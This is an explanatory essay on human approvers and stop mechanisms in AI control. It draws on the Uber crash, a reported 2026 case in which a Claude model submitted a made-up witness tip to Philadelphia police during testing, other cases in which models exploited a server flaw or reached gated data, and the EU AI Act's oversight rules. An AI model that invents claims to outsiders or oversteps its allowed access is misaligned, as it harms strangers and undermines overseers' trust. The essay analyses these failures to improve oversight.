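A backup approver makes unanswered escalations less common. If the first approver answers within 15 minutes 90% of the time, about three of the 32 daily escalations go unanswered. An equally reliable backup reduces this to about one every three days, provided that the two approvers' absences are unrelated, which isn't the case if both attend the same weekly meeting.

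Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who decides what to do next. Stopping the model does not depend on how quickly that person responds.

Stopping an agent is easy to justify during a test, since Anthropic can run the test again, but stopping one halfway through moving a database could destroy data. For each type of task, engineers should define a safe way to stop, such as undoing the current step and then withdrawing the agent's credentials. They should also rehearse the stop a few times a year, because a stop button that nobody has tried may be one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

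### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was looking at her phone.

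The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which the NTSB said made the weak supervision worse.

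The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. When it recognised that a collision was coming, it delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system. If the operator did nothing, the car would keep going, so her attention was the main protection against software mistakes.

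The operator could have braked at any time, so giving an approver a stop button is not enough. Someone also has to check that the approver is reading the cases, and the system has to be reasonably safe when the approver isn't. A second operator might not have prevented the crash, since the experiments on shared monitoring suggest that two people may both relax if nobody checks each person's performance.

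The car misperceived what was in front of it and wasn't trying to get past its operator. The operator also had to watch continuously for dangers that came with almost no warning, while an approver receives separate cases that can wait. The crash is good evidence that human attention can fail under a weak manager, but we can learn little from it about how people would cope with an agent that chooses to act when they are distracted.

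Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The EDPS uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the risk that a human operator can absorb the blame for a technical system's failure, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its driver. A company that puts one approver's name on every decision should be careful not to put the approver in this position by accident. Its managers should have to sign off on the approver's caseload, the default outcomes and the thresholds, so that they share responsibility for them.

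### Who may stop an agent

Stopping agents should be easier than restarting them. At the software company, a reviewer could suspend a single agent for an hour without asking anyone, and the approver could suspend any number of agents for as long as necessary. Restarting them would require the approver and someone outside the affected project to agree in writing on what has changed.

With these powers, a reviewer who is careless or has a grudge could keep interrupting a team's work, so her power should cover one agent at a time and expire after an hour. ICO's *Human review*, the British data protection regulator's guidance on checking AI decisions, advises organisations to have a way to re-examine or overturn reviewers' decisions in case a reviewer goes rogue.

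The guidance also advises organisations to make reviewers independent and able to influence senior-level decisions, and to reflect this in job descriptions and reporting lines. For an approver, the most important question is who loses when work stops. Suppose the head of sales approves escalations from the sales agents. A leaked payments table would hurt the whole company, but a late report would hurt him this week. If he behaves as though a miss is only four times as bad as a needless stop, he won't refuse an escalation until the probability of harm exceeds 20%. He would then let through most of the escalations he should refuse under the company's own ratio of 59.

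The approver should therefore report to someone without a delivery deadline, such as the head of security, and nobody should set targets for how many cases the approver lets through. The sales team should still be able to explain what a delay would cost, because that affects the threshold, but it should do so in writing and through someone other than the approver's manager.

A completely independent approver, who is never affected by delays, has little reason to avoid them and may suspend agents for trivial reasons. Teams that lose too many hours to this will try to work without the monitored agents. The company can limit the problem by reporting the total time lost to stops every month to the people who set the thresholds. If the total is too high, they can change the rules for everyone instead of pressuring one approver.

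An approver will find it easier to stop the agents if they know the work can be done another way. The ICO suggests having a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system, with an agreed period for developers to fix it. At the software company, employees could produce the most important sales reports by hand for two or three days.

### Protection for mistaken stops, and records of reasons

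When an approver follows the 1.7% threshold, most of the actions they refuse will turn out to be harmless. If every escalation had the average 6.6% chance of being harmful, 14 out of 15 refusals would block a harmless action. A manager who criticises the approver for these refusals is punishing them for following the company's rule, and the approver will probably demand more evidence of harm before refusing next time.

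The company should judge a stop by what the approver knew when making it. A written policy could promise that a stop made in good faith and for a recorded reason won't hurt the approver's pay, promotion or assignments. The policy should also cover reviewers who use their one-hour power. It shouldn't protect stops made without a reason, or someone who repeatedly ignores facts on the screen.

A good record takes a minute or two to write. For the payments command, it might read:

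| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused the command and suspended the agent at 14:10 |
| Evidence | The report's code doesn't use payment data. The employee who set the task says he didn't ask for it. |
| Estimated chance of harm | 30% |
| Strongest reason to allow it | Finance may want payment data in next month's report |
| Would change the decision | A written request from finance that predates the command |
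| Look again | Tomorrow at 10:00, by the backup approver |

The ICO recommends recording every occasion on which a person overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. In AI control, approvals need records at least as much as refusals do, because an employee usually complains within hours if an approver wrongly refuses an action, but a wrong approval may prompt no complaint.

The company can also use the estimates to check how well the approver judges risk. If the approver gave each of 200 cases a 5% chance of harm, about ten should turn out to be harmful. If 30 do, the approver is underestimating the risk. The company will learn whether dismissed cases were harmful only if someone investigates a random sample of them more thoroughly. The investigators should not see the approver's estimates until they have finished.

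### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police later found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

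ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its AI model's false tip on 28 September and informed the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip 72 days after it was sent and warned the police nine days later, for a total of 81 days.

A better approver could have shortened only the last nine days. The company can set a deadline for telling outsiders about harm to them and make one person responsible for meeting it. The deadline could be modelled on EU data protection law, which generally requires organisations to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

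The other 72 days were a failure of detection. According to ABC News, Claude's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. Under the sorting procedure described earlier, anything an agent sends to an outside organisation and can't take back would wait for a person to review it. A reviewer would have needed only a few seconds to see that an AI model can't have witnessed anything on a street in Philadelphia.

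Of the three cases, this one comes closest to an AI misbehaving on its own, because nobody asked the model to invent a witness. But its vague task and incomplete instructions are enough to explain the tip without a hidden goal. The model also made no reported attempt to get past a reviewer or approver, so we can't tell from this case how well an approver would do against a model trying to hide its action. The case does show that a harmless-looking test can affect strangers for months before anyone notices.

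The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the incidents to be minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This broad stop protects outsiders even when no monitor flags the action and no approver is available.

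### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products or in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that writes sales reports probably isn't, but one that screens job applicants generally would be.

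Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and decide not to use it or to override it. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. For AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The Act doesn't expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion.

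The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least shouldn't fall on providers alone. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which are mostly up to the deployer, the organisation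 that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making those people aware of automation bias, though Article 26 doesn't mention it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since warnings have not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong advice. They think the Act should instead be read as requiring measures that reduce automation bias, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective.

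A provider might also err in the other direction and design its system to make overseers doubt every output, because the resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people affected rather than the provider. In signal detection terms, this would lower the overseers' criterion without improving their d′.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since an overseer may accept a wrong output for many other reasons. It may also be unclear whether the decision was wrong. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness limit of 80%, but the employer might still consider the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including timestamps that might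 suggest inattention.

This objection is weaker for many of the actions that AI control deals with, because the facts, such as whether the sales report uses payment data, are easier to establish. Planted test cases also provide repeated decisions with known answers, which a single disputed case does not. A company could use them to show a regulator how often the monitor's score had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.
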